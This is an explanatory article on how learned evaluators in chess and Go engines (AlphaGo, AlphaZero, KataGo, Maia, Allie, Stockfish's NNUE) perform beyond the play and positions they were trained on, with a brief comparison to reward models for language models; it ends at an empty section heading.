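# What game engines show about learned evaluators used beyond their training distribution

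## What does an evaluator do in a game engine, and what lies beyond its training?

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. Its two main parts are a search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluator, which estimates the expected result from a given position. The technical literature often calls the evaluator a "value function". The textbook *Learning to Play* by Plaat (2020) traces this design to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, who sketched it for chess around 1950.

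Engineers used to write the evaluator by hand, and it mostly counted pieces. Now it is usually a neural network trained on games, often weaker ones than the finished engine plays. Engines are therefore a well-measured case of a learned evaluator guiding play that is stronger than the play it learned from. Developers of language models rely on a similar arrangement but have fewer ways to check it.

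Game engines need an evaluator because they cannot search every line of play to the end of the game. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, which gives roughly 10^123 lines of play. For Go, the figures are about 250 and 150, which give roughly 10^360. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) uses these move counts and game lengths to explain why exhaustive search is infeasible. An engine therefore stops its search early and uses the evaluator to judge the positions it has reached.

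### The two games

In chess, each side tries to win by trapping the enemy king (checkmate), but many games between strong players end in a draw. An engine rates a position with one number, which is positive if White stands better. The unit used to be a pawn, so +1.00 meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, have since tied the unit to results. In their FAQ, +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.00 means equal chances of winning and losing, with a draw nearly certain. They fitted the conversion to fast games that Stockfish played against itself, so the number is a forecast for games of that kind.

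The whole engine, including its search, produces that number. The evaluator alone scores the position as it stands. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) illustrates the difference with the Greek gift, where White gives up a bishop for a pawn next to the black king. Without lookahead, a sensible score is slightly positive, because the pieces are equal and White has perhaps a little more space. Searching deeper shows that all of Black's replies lead to checkmate or a large gain of pieces for White, so the score jumps.

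Go looks simpler, and the British Go Association's *How to Play* fits the rules on one page. Two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns placing a stone on an intersection of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed, and each player tries to surround more empty territory than the other. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the grid lines. Stones of one colour on adjacent points form a string and share their liberties. An opponent who fills a string's last liberty captures the whole string and takes it off the board.

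Life and death in Go follow from the rule that a player may not fill the last liberty of their own stones unless the move captures something. A group (one or more neighbouring strings of the same colour) is permanently alive if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, and filling either one first would be an illegal self-capture. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is dead, though its stones may stay on the board until the end of the game, when the players remove them.

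A Go evaluator therefore has to predict correctly whether each group will survive, sometimes many moves before the outcome is visible on the board. In the best-known failure, the cyclic attack, the opponent captures a ring-shaped group that the program had scored as safe.

### Three things a score can estimate

The question "How good is this position?" has at least three precise meanings. Here a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 for the player about to move.

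The optimal value, v*, is the result under perfect play by both sides. At the end of the game it is simply the result. Anywhere earlier,

v*(s) = the largest value of −v*(s′) over all positions s′ that one move can reach,

with the minus sign because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the mover. There is no uncertainty in v*. A chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and +0.3 is not a possible answer.

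A policy is a rule or network that gives each possible move a probability. The value under policy p, written v^p, is the average result when p picks the moves for both sides from a given position onward. This value can be a fraction such as +0.3, and it depends on which policy is playing.

v* and v^p can differ greatly. In a position where White must find the only winning move five times in a row, and any mistake loses, perfect play gives v* = +1. A policy that finds each of those moves 80% of the time finds all five with probability 0.8^5, about 0.33, so v^p is about −0.34. An evaluator that returns −0.34 here correctly predicts the policy's average result but not the result of perfect play.

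The remaining candidate target is the score a deeper search would return. An engineer can run a long search on a position, record the score, and train the evaluator to give that score without searching. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s already adjusted its evaluator towards the results of its own search, as Plaat recounts. This target is usually closer to v* than the evaluator's old score, but it includes any errors made by the deeper search.

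AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap, shows why the distinction matters in practice. Silver and colleagues wanted v*, but they could only collect the results of games between copies of one policy, so they trained the network to estimate v^p and used it in place of v*. The network therefore approximates v^p, which in turn approximates v*. More data and a bigger network bring the network closer to v^p, but they don't bring v^p closer to v*, because more games by the same policy only give a more exact estimate of that policy's value.

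### Alpha-beta search

Chess engines mostly use alpha-beta search, which assumes both sides play their best moves and skips lines that cannot change the choice. Plaat works through about the smallest tree that shows how this works. The player to move has two options, A and B. The opponent has two replies to each, which makes four final positions, or leaves. Higher scores are better for the player.

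The search goes down A first, and the evaluator scores its two leaves at 3 and 6. The opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the player, so A is worth 3. The search then goes down B, where the first leaf scores 2. The opponent can hold the player to 2 or less after B, but A already guarantees 3. The player will not choose B whatever its last leaf is worth, so the search skips that leaf. The root gets the value 3 and the engine plays A.

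Skipping one leaf in four is a small saving, but the fraction skipped grows with depth. With ten moves in every position and a depth of six, the full tree has a million leaves. If the search happens to try the best move first in every position, it needs to score only 1,999 of them. It can then look about twice as far ahead in the time a full search would take.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Go engines mostly use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree one position at a time and averages the scores found below each move. Each step consists of selection, expansion, evaluation and backup. Engines run hundreds or millions of steps per move, and the number of steps (visits) is the usual measure of search effort.

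Selection starts at the current position and walks down the existing tree, at each point taking the move with the highest sum of average score and exploration bonus. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, give the rule for AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo that learned Go, chess and Japanese chess purely from self-play, that is, from games against itself:

Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

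Here Q(a) is the average score found so far below move a, P(a) is the probability that the policy network gave the move in advance, N(a) is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position it starts from, and C sets how much exploration is worth. Take made-up numbers for a position with two moves, 16 visits so far and C = 1:

| Move | Visits N(a) | Average Q(a) | Policy P(a) | Bonus | Sum |
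|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| B | 3 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

B gets the next visit despite its worse average, because the search has visited it only three times. The search continues down from B until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. Expansion adds that position, and evaluation runs the network on it once. Suppose the network returns −0.30 from the point of view of the player to move at the top of the tree. Backup carries that value back up the path, so B now has four visits and an average of (3 × 0.10 − 0.30) / 4 = 0. The search picks A on the next step. When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues prefer this to playing the move with the best average because a few outlier scores affect it less.

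AlphaGo combined the network's score at each new position with the result of a quick game that a fast, weak policy played to the end. AlphaZero dropped the quick games and relied on the evaluator alone, except where a line of play reached the end of the game.

Evaluator errors therefore affect the two searches differently. In the alpha-beta example, the 3 at the root is a copy of one leaf's score, including any error in it. MCTS averages scores, so an error in one score out of a thousand directly shifts the average by only a thousandth of the error, though it also affects which positions the search visits next. Averaging doesn't reduce an error shared by every position below a move.

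### Elo

Results between engines usually come as Elo ratings. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If one player stands D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For D = 230, the power of ten is 10^(−0.575), about 0.27, and 1/1.27 is 0.79. Silver and colleagues equate the same gap with a 79% chance of winning. The international chess federation's conversion table (FIDE, 2023) also gives 0.79 for gaps from 226 to 235 points.

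When the rating gap is large, the weaker side is expected to score almost nothing. *PAWN* (2026) rates the original Stockfish at 2747 and Stockfish 18 at 3692, so by the formula the old version should score less than half a point in a hundred games against the new one. Draws bring ratings closer together. In the Stockfish FAQ's example, a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory but corresponds to a rating difference of only about 60 points. The FAQ also warns against comparing ratings from different pools of opponents, which rules out most comparisons between engine and human ratings.

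### Two meanings of "beyond its training"

People who say that an evaluator works beyond its training may mean either of two things.

Saying that an evaluator works beyond its training may mean that it guides play stronger than the play that supplied its labels. AlphaGo's evaluator, for example, was trained on the results of games in which a policy network played itself, choosing moves without any search. Silver and colleagues report that this policy, still without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. A version of AlphaGo that searched and scored positions with the evaluator alone, without playing out quick games, had a rating about 880 points above Pachi's, which corresponds to an expected score above 99%. Pachi had four times as many simulations per move in the second comparison, so the real improvement was if anything larger. The policy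 network that proposed moves to the search contributed to this improvement, but an evaluator trained only on the results of games played without search could still guide much stronger play. The positions it scored were ordinary Go positions, roughly like those in the training data.

In the other sense, an evaluator is beyond its training when it meets kinds of position that were rare or absent in its training distribution, the range and frequency of inputs on which it trained. Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on 53 chess puzzles built to fool engines. Some were fortresses, where the side with far fewer pieces holds a draw because the opponent has no way to break in. Such positions almost never come up in self-play. With a million simulations per position, AlphaZero solved 3.64% of the set. The researchers then trained a version that could start some of its self-play games from the puzzle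 positions. This version solved 96.23% without having been shown the solutions.

Weak labels cannot explain that difference, because both versions learned by the same method from the results of their own games and used the same search in the test. They differed in which positions they had practised. The gain carried over to similar puzzles, and the version that had practised such puzzles solved 88% of those the researchers held back at random. But practice on one fortress-like position helped little with a different one (12%).

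The two kinds of stretch can therefore occur separately. AlphaGo's evaluator surpassed its labels on familiar kinds of positions, while AlphaZero's failed on unfamiliar ones because it lacked practice with them. In real play the two tend to occur together, since a stronger search leads to positions that the weaker teachers seldom reached.

A network can do well on some kinds of position missing from its training data and badly on others. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) removed from a chess dataset every board with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, such as three white queens, or with two same-side bishops on squares of one colour. They trained a network on the rest to predict Stockfish's preferred move. On puzzles, it matched the expert move 70.5% of the time for familiar kinds of board and 67.7%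 for the removed kinds. On non-puzzle boards, the rate fell from 56% for familiar kinds to about 30% for the removed kinds. Some of that fall is probably harmless, because a player with three queens often has many winning moves and the network gets no credit for picking a different one from Stockfish. On artificial boards with up to fifteen knights, the rate fell to 2%. This network is a policy and not an evaluator, so the figures are only a loose guide to how evaluators behave, but they suggest that some positions outside the training data are much further from it than others.

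### Reward models

A reward model is a network trained to score the outputs of another model, usually a language model. Typically, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Developers then use the scores to train the language model or to choose the best of several answers. As with an evaluator in a game engine, a learned score replaces a judgement that would be impractical to make every time, and an optimiser pushes towards whatever scores well. A reward model can also be used beyond its training in both ways. The comparisons may come from judges less capable than the model being trained, and that model may drift towards kinds of answer that the judges never saw. However, the rules of Go determine the result of a finished game, while no such rules determine how good an essay or a piece of advice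 is.

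## How far past its teachers can a network play?

Few of today's top engines learned from human games. Only some versions of AlphaGo fit the popular account of superhuman programs that studied weaker human players and then surpassed them, and those fit it only in part. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, and the leading open-source Go program, KataGo, learned from games against themselves, with a search choosing the moves. In chess, the evaluator in Stockfish, which continues to dominate engine tournaments, learned from engine analysis rather than from the results of human games.

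The game networks most similar to a reward model trained on human preferences are those trained only on human games and then combined with search. Of the several that researchers have built, the one that has played the most games against people reached the level of strong human players but did not go far beyond it.

### AlphaGo's networks

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind began by training a policy network to predict the moves of strong human Go players. The training data came from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, with about 30 million positions in total. The players ranked from 6 to 9 dan, the upper end of the server's scale. Silver and colleagues report that the network predicted the human player's move correctly in 57% of positions not used in training.

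A copy of this network then played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy's moves in each game more probable if it won and less probable if it lost. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network, which had only learned to imitate people.

The team needed two attempts to train the evaluator. In the first, they reused the human games and trained a network to predict the final result from every position. Its mean squared error (the average squared difference between forecast and result) was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on games outside the training set. A game contains about 180 positions, each differing from the one before by a single stone, and all of them are labelled with the same result. The 30 million positions therefore held only 160,000 independent results, and the network could memorise the result of each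 game instead of learning to evaluate positions.

For the second attempt, the program played 30 million new games, and the team kept one position from each. In each game, the imitating policy played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one random legal move, and the improved policy then played both sides to the end. The team kept the position right after the random move and labeled it with the game's final result. The random move adds variety without distorting the label, because the improved policy plays every move after it.

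This time the error was 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on test positions. Self-play games may be easier or harder to predict than human ones, so the test error of 0.234 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.37. The gap between training and test error fell from 0.18 to 0.008, which is a better sign that the memorising had stopped.

Silver and colleagues then rated different combinations of the imitating policy, the evaluator and AlphaGo's quick games, all on one machine with five seconds per move.

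| What chose the move | Elo |
|---|---|
| Human-imitating policy, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with that policy and the evaluator | 2,177 |
| Search with that policy and quick games | 2,416 |
| Search with that policy, the evaluator and quick games | 2,890 |

The improved policy, whose games supplied the evaluator's labels, has no rating in this list. Its scores of 85% against Pachi and 80% against the imitating policy suggest a rating between 1,600 and 1,760. On that estimate, the version with the evaluator and no quick games was about 400 to 600 points stronger than the improved policy, and the full program was more than 1,100 points stronger.

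The evaluator accounts for only part of the program's strength. A search using only quick games played better than one using only the evaluator, probably in part because quick games run to the real end of the game, where the rules determine the score. Adding the evaluator to a search that already used quick games raised its rating by 474 points.

The program can also be compared roughly with its human teachers. Two commercial programs that had reached 6 dan on KGS scored about 1,900 in the same tournament, and Silver and colleagues equate one rank with roughly 230 points. The imitating network scored 1,517, almost two ranks below the weakest players it had learned from. With search and the evaluator, the program was about four ranks above 6 dan, which would put it past the 9-dan players as well.

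### Why the weaker policy guided the search

AlphaGo used a human-imitating policy to propose moves to the search because it worked better there than its strongest policy, which was trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues say this is "presumably" because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training favours the single best one.

The selection rule for tree search makes this plausible. Suppose a position has had 100 visits, C = 1, and the search has not yet tried a certain good move. If the policy gives that move a probability of 0.2, its exploration bonus is 0.2 × √100 / 1 = 2. All average scores lie between −1 and 1, so the move will almost certainly get a visit. If a more confident policy gives it 0.001, the bonus is 0.01, and the search may never visit it. A policy that is usually right but gives almost no probability to other moves therefore leaves the search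 little chance to correct its mistakes.

The evaluator, by contrast, needs labels close to the result of perfect play. A stronger policy provides better labels because it loses fewer won positions. The AlphaGo team trained evaluators on games from each policy, and AlphaGo played better with the one trained on the stronger policy's games.

More search also raised AlphaGo's rating by almost 1,000 points, with no change to the networks or their labels. At two seconds per move, it rated 2,203 on a single search thread with 8 graphics processors, 2,890 on 40 threads, and 3,140 when distributed over 176 processors. Increasing the number of processors to 280 added only another 28 points.

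### The self-play loop

For the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, DeepMind trained the evaluator on fast games by AlphaGo itself, search included, and repeated the cycle several times. AlphaGo Zero made this cycle the whole of its training. It started from a network with random weights and no human games, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe. One network gives both the move probabilities p and the score v, and the loop runs as follows:

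1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before every move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, and the share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π.
2. The program picks its move using π. At the end of the game the rules determine the winner, which gives every position a label z: +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
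3. Training adjusts the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games, so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over and produces the next games.

Step 3 minimises the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all moves a. The last term is a small penalty on large network weights θ, which limits memorising. To see what the other terms do, suppose the network scores a position at v = 0.2 and the player to move wins. The first term is 0.8² = 0.64, and it shrinks as v rises towards 1. Suppose also that the network gave two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the search spent 30% of its visits on the first and 70% on the second. The middle term is then −0.3 log 0.6 − 0.7 log 0.4, about 0.79. It reaches its minimum of about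 0.61 when the network's probabilities equal the search's.

The loop makes progress because the search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so copying π improves the policy. The result z comes from games between players that search, so v estimates the value of that stronger play. The next search then starts from better probabilities and scores.

In every round of training, the network learns from a stronger player, which is the same network searching with 1,600 simulations per move. The finished engine surpasses that teacher mainly because it searches longer, taking five seconds per move in the rating tournament compared with about 0.4 seconds in training.

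After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move without lookahead, reached 3,055. By the Elo formula, this 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. That rate is too low to check by playing, but the gap is clearly large.

Even so, 3,055 is a high rating for a program that doesn't look ahead. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144 in the same tournament, with its search running on 176 graphics processors. The loop had trained a network that, without any search, was nearly as strong as the older program was with one.

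Silver and colleagues also played a 100-game match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero won 89 to 11. Starting from human games was evidently unnecessary, but the match doesn't establish that it hurt Master, because Master also used hand-designed inputs and quick simulated games, which Zero did not.

Progress came from network design as well as from better labels. In a separate experiment, the team trained four network designs on one fixed set of self-play games and gave them all the same search. Changing from AlphaGo's older type of network to a residual network, in which the input to each block of layers also skips past it and joins its output, added more than 600 Elo. Merging the policy and the evaluator into one network added about another 600. Two engines trained on the same games can therefore differ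 by about 1,200 Elo, so the strength of a network's teachers is a poor guide to how well it will play.

AlphaZero and KataGo's main networks come from the same kind of loop. KataGo's runs partly on computers lent by volunteers.

### The training distribution moves with the play

Self-play keeps producing new training games as the network improves, whereas a fixed set would become outdated. A stronger network reaches new kinds of position, and the next round of training includes those positions and their results. AlphaGo Zero also added random noise to the search's starting probabilities and varied its first 30 moves, so it tried some moves that the network rated poorly.

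After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero chased captures like a human beginner. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of life and death, and after 70 hours it played balanced games with several fights at once. It also took up and later dropped various corner openings. The 3-3 invasion was the most frequent at 47 hours, and the program later preferred a variation that professionals had not known. It came to understand ladders, capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things human players learn.

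As a network's play changes, new kinds of position enter its training data and old ones leave. AlphaGo Zero trained on its latest 500,000 games, less than 2% of the 29 million it played in its longer run. If good play stops producing some kind of position, the network stops training on it. Silver and colleagues saw no sudden forgetting in AlphaGo Zero's overall strength, but a rating based on ordinary games would barely change if the network lost skill in positions that those games don't reach.

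Networks with special training show how closely a network's skill depends on what it trained on. KataGo's *Extra Networks* offers one that trained for months only on 9-by-9 boards and warns that it "will have forgotten" how to evaluate other sizes accurately. KataGo's official networks start to play nonsense on boards more than 30 lines wide. In May 2025, a volunteer released a version with months of extra training on large boards, where it almost always beats the official networks. Another volunteer's network, from September 2025, appears to have trained for strength against superhuman opponents. According to KataGo, it may play poor moves when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations.

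### Imitating people without search

The purest test of the popular premise uses a network that learned only from human games. The best-known example is Maia, a family of chess networks that Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. They based its design on Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, but trained it entirely on games from Lichess, a free chess site. Each network imitates players in one rating band. Maia predicts the human move up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish.

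The strength of such a network depends on whom it imitates. Jacob, Wu and colleagues note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) that the weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they copy, provided they choose their most probable moves. The strongest, which imitates players rated 1900 to 1999, falls hundreds of rating points short of them, except perhaps in very fast games. Networks that imitate Go experts show a similar shortfall.

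*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the first half of this pattern. A network that copies a crowd of players perfectly cannot beat the best of them, because its expected result in each position is the average of theirs. It can beat the best player if it always plays its most probable move, which works like a majority vote.

A network that always plays the most common move among the players it learned from avoids mistakes that vary from player to player, but repeats mistakes that most of them share. For example, in a position with one good move and four bad ones, each player might find the good move 60% of the time and otherwise pick a bad one at random. A network that copied how often they chose each move would also find the good move 60% of the time, while one that always played their most common move would find it every time. But if 60% of the players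 chose the same bad move, the network that played the most common move would make that mistake every time.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on Lichess games by players rated below a cap. The networks were given only the written moves, not the board positions. Those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 when they always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability. Most of the benefit of playing that move, instead of sampling at random, came from a few positions. The change raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions.

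The network trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data lacked variety. They argue that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in that way. Players in the higher-rated datasets did choose more similar moves, which is consistent with this explanation, though the measurement covers only positions common enough to compare. A simpler possibility is that 1500 is roughly the most such a network can reach, since all three networks were the same size and played without seeing the board.

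Voting can only promote moves that people already play. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their result is not evidence that a network can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Adding a search to human-trained networks

A search can find moves that few of the teachers would have chosen. Jacob and colleagues tested how much search adds to the strongest Maia network in chess and to a Go network that they trained on about 73,000 professional games. Each network supplied a policy and an evaluator learned from human games. The search used only 50 simulations per move, which is very few by engine standards.

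They treat tree search as a compromise between winning and staying close to the human policy. Approximately, it chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(τ‖π)

where Q(a) is the average score below move a, τ is the human-trained policy, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from τ. The weight λ is about C / √N, with C and N the exploration constant and the number of visits from the selection rule. At 50 simulations, C = 10 gives a λ of about 1.4 and keeps the search close to human habits. C = 0.5 gives about 0.07 and lets the evaluator decide nearly everything.

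The table gives the share of points each searching version won against the same network without search. It also shows how often each version predicted the move a human player of the target level made.

| C | Chess: score | Chess: moves predicted | Go: score | Go: moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 53.6% | 73.2% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 54.0% | 80.5% | 58.3% |
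| 2 | 88.0% | 54.3% | 87.6% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 92.2% | 53.8% | 94.6% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 94.4% | 52.4% | 96.4% | 57.1% |

With C at 2 or above, the search made the networks both stronger and more human-like. Good players also look ahead, and imitation had captured their first impulses better than their calculation. With smaller values of C, the networks kept getting stronger but played less like the people they had learned from. In chess, the search improved predictions most for players rated above those the network had learned from, so it seems to have changed the network's play in the way people's play changes as they improve.

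The top scores correspond to gains of about 490 Elo in chess and 570 in Go over the network's own unassisted play. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people, and ratings from games among related programs tend to run high. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's games against human champions in their rating pool for this reason. The strongest Maia starts hundreds of points below its teachers, so a gain of 490 Elo may do little more than close that gap.

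Allie, a later chess program, did play people. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained it on 91 million fast games from Lichess. The network receives both players' ratings and predicts the next move, the time a person would spend on it, and the result of the game. Its evaluator's only training labels were the results of human games. It predicted those results about as well as Stockfish did after searching a million positions, partly because Allie received the players' ratings and Stockfish did not. Forecasting a game between two people is also a different task from finding the result of perfect play.

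Over several weeks, versions of Allie and Maia played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Against opponents rated around 2500, Allie performed as follows:

| Version of Allie | Performance rating |
|---|---|
| Samples moves from its policy | 2,136 |
| Always plays its most probable move | 2,260 |
| Searches 50 simulations per move | 2,318 |
| Searches 50 on average, more where people think longer | 2,528 |

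Always playing the most probable move helped, as the voting argument predicts, but still left Allie 240 points below its opponents. Adding a fixed amount of search to each move closed a little more of the gap. Concentrating the same average amount of search on the positions where a person would stop to think brought Allie level with its opponents.

Allie's designers built it to play level with any opponent, so its result is not an upper limit for evaluators trained on human games. It does show that the outcomes of human games alone can support play at 2500 on Lichess, better than about 99.6% of the site's players, with very little search. However, doubling the network's size barely improved its predictions of human moves, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the limited number of human games available.

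In July 2024, KataGo's developers released a similar network for Go, which predicts the moves of players of different ranks and periods. In the release notes, they compare its play without search to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" and expect it to predict top players less well, because those players do read ahead. The network normally runs alongside one of KataGo's self-play networks, so the pair's strength would be weak evidence of how well a network trained only on human data can play.

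None of these programs combined a human-trained evaluator with as much search as top engines use. The AlphaGo Zero team did so as a control, training AlphaGo Zero's own network design on the KGS games and giving it the same kind of search. They also solved the memorising problem by merging the evaluator with the policy and giving the game result only a hundredth of its normal weight in the loss. The error on unseen KGS games was 0.185, compared with 0.37 in the first AlphaGo attempt, so human games can train a sound evaluator.

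The human-trained program was strong from the start and predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of self-play. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, so the human-trained program was probably weaker than that version too.

Its evaluator was also worse at predicting human results. On professional games that neither network had seen, the human-trained evaluator had an error of 0.207, compared with 0.177 for the self-play evaluator, which had never seen a human game. These figures come from the table of errors in the paper by Silver and colleagues, though a sentence in the text states the reverse. The KGS players were mostly amateurs, which may explain some of the difference.

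## How does Stockfish's small network guide a deep search?

Stockfish uses a smaller network than AlphaGo Zero did and searches more positions. The network is small enough for an ordinary processor to run in under a microsecond, according to Stockfish's developers, and an alpha-beta search applies it to millions of positions per second. The network was trained mainly to predict engine scores, at first Stockfish's own and later Leela's.

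### From board to score

The evaluator is an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. Yu Nasu introduced the design in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess (Lombardo, 2024, *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*). Stockfish adopted it in August 2020. The 2020 network is the easiest to follow, and cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* describes its full layout.

The input is a list of yes-or-no features, each pairing the square of a king with the type and square of one other piece. One feature, for example, is "my king is on e1 and my knight is on g1". The king can be on any of 64 squares, and the other piece can be any of ten kinds (five per side) on any of 64 squares, which makes 40,960 features. Another 64 unused features, apparently left over from shogi, bring the total to 41,024.

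The network uses two of these lists, one for each king. Each list describes the board from that king's side and divides the pieces into "mine" and "theirs", so the same weights work for White and Black. Because every feature includes a king's square, the network can learn that a knight matters more when it is near a king.

The score then takes three steps:

1. Every feature has 256 weights. For each list, the network adds up the weights of the features that are on, plus a fixed offset. This gives 256 sums per king.
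2. The network puts the sums for the player about to move first and the opponent's second. It raises any of the 512 numbers below 0 to 0 and lowers any above 127 to 127.
3. Two small layers with 32 outputs each, followed by a single output, turn these numbers into a score for the player about to move.

The first layer has about 10.5 million weights, and the later layers have only about 17,500 in total. All the arithmetic uses small integers, with 16-bit weights in the first layer and 8-bit weights in the others, because a processor can handle many small integers in one instruction.

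The network's input omits some facts about the position, such as whether a king may still castle. The network gives only a quick estimate, and the search, which applies the full rules, has to account for what the network misses.

Later networks have kept the general design and added inputs. In November 2025 the developers added features for pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other's square (NCM, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, 2025). The new version was about 14 Elo stronger in tests on one family of processors. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, also has features for pairs of pawns.

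### What one move changes

Suppose the kings stand on e1 and e8 and White moves a knight from g1 to f3. In White's list, the feature "my king on e1, my knight on g1" switches off and "my king on e1, my knight on f3" switches on. In Black's list, the two corresponding features for "their knight" change, and all other features in both lists stay the same.

The network therefore keeps its old sums. For each list, it subtracts the 256 weights of the feature that turned off and adds the 256 weights of the one that turned on, for a total of 1,024 additions and subtractions across both lists. Rebuilding the sums from scratch at the start of a game, when there are 30 pieces besides the kings, would take 15,360 additions. Computing them from both full lists, zeros included, would take about 21 million multiplications.

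A capture switches off one more feature in each list. A king move takes more computation because every feature in that king's own list includes the king's square, so the network has to rebuild that half. When the search takes back a move to try another, it can reverse the last change. This method suits alpha-beta search well because the search mostly steps between positions one move apart.

Stockfish's developers measured the benefit of incremental updates on a 2023 version and published the results in *Useful data*, a page of the project's wiki. Without them, the engine's speed fell from about 1.29 million positions per second to 0.70 million, and it lost about 68 Elo. The network's scores were the same in both cases, so the whole loss came from searching fewer positions.

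### Speed against accuracy

In cp4space's comparison from the time of the change, Stockfish searched about 100 million positions per second with its handwritten evaluator and 50 million with the network, while Leela searched about 40,000. These speeds are for typical set-ups, not equal hardware, because Leela's much larger network needs a graphics processor. On the largest machines, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second.

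Stockfish got stronger even though the network halved its speed. In August 2020, its developers reported that the first network gained about 93 Elo over the handwritten evaluator in 60,000 fast games. By August 2023, when they deleted the handwritten evaluator, they put it at about 250 Elo behind, according to a wiki passage quoted in the forum thread *SF wiki exploration*.

The trade-off still comes up whenever the developers consider a new network. One from August 2026, described in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), is slightly slower than its predecessor. It won 97,403 and lost 98,082 of 376,800 fast games, but at a much longer time limit it won 18,989 and lost 18,641. Both differences are under 2 Elo. When the testers limited the number of positions instead of the time, the network did about as well as its predecessor in fast games, so its slowness probably explains why it lost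 more of the timed fast games than it won. The network was adopted even though the developer could not say why it improved with longer thinking.

### Where the labels came from

Stockfish's first networks learned to predict scores from the old engine, which had searched millions of positions to a moderate depth using its handwritten evaluator. Stockfish then ran its usual search with the new network as the evaluator, so it could play better than the searches that had produced those scores.

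Developers can repeat the process, using searches with the new network to label data for the next one, much as in AlphaGo Zero's loop. At one stage the best networks had trained on 16 billion positions, each scored by a search nine plies (half-moves) deep, according to the notes to the training program *nnue-pytorch*.

In June 2021 Stockfish switched to a network trained on data from Leela, and Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced the change the same day. The two projects had agreed to share their data and tools. Leela's data comes from self-play guided by a far larger network. A few weeks later, in *NNUE training set generation*, the engine programmer Apostol asked other developers what data the newest Stockfish had been trained on. Connor McMonigle answered that Leela had labeled most of the positions. The rest came from Stockfish playing itself at a fixed depth.

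The developers trained the current network, in Stockfish 19, on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. They measured a gain of up to 44 Elo over Stockfish 18, and the new version won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost.

Independent testers had only begun to rate Stockfish 19 when Banks (2026) published *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, the results of a volunteer testing group. Stockfish 18 was at or near the top. In Chess324, a variant with shuffled starting positions, it led with 3829 points to 3822 for another engine, Reckless. In Fischer Random chess, which also shuffles the pieces, Reckless had 4101, Stockfish 18 had 4093 and Leela had 4080. The margins of error overlap in both lists, so the order could easily change.

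These ratings make Stockfish a poor example of an engine with weak teachers, because Leela, which now supplies the labels, plays about as well as Stockfish. Stockfish's small network presumably evaluates a single position less accurately than Leela's large one, but it can score over a thousand positions in the time Leela takes to score one.

### Mixing scores with results

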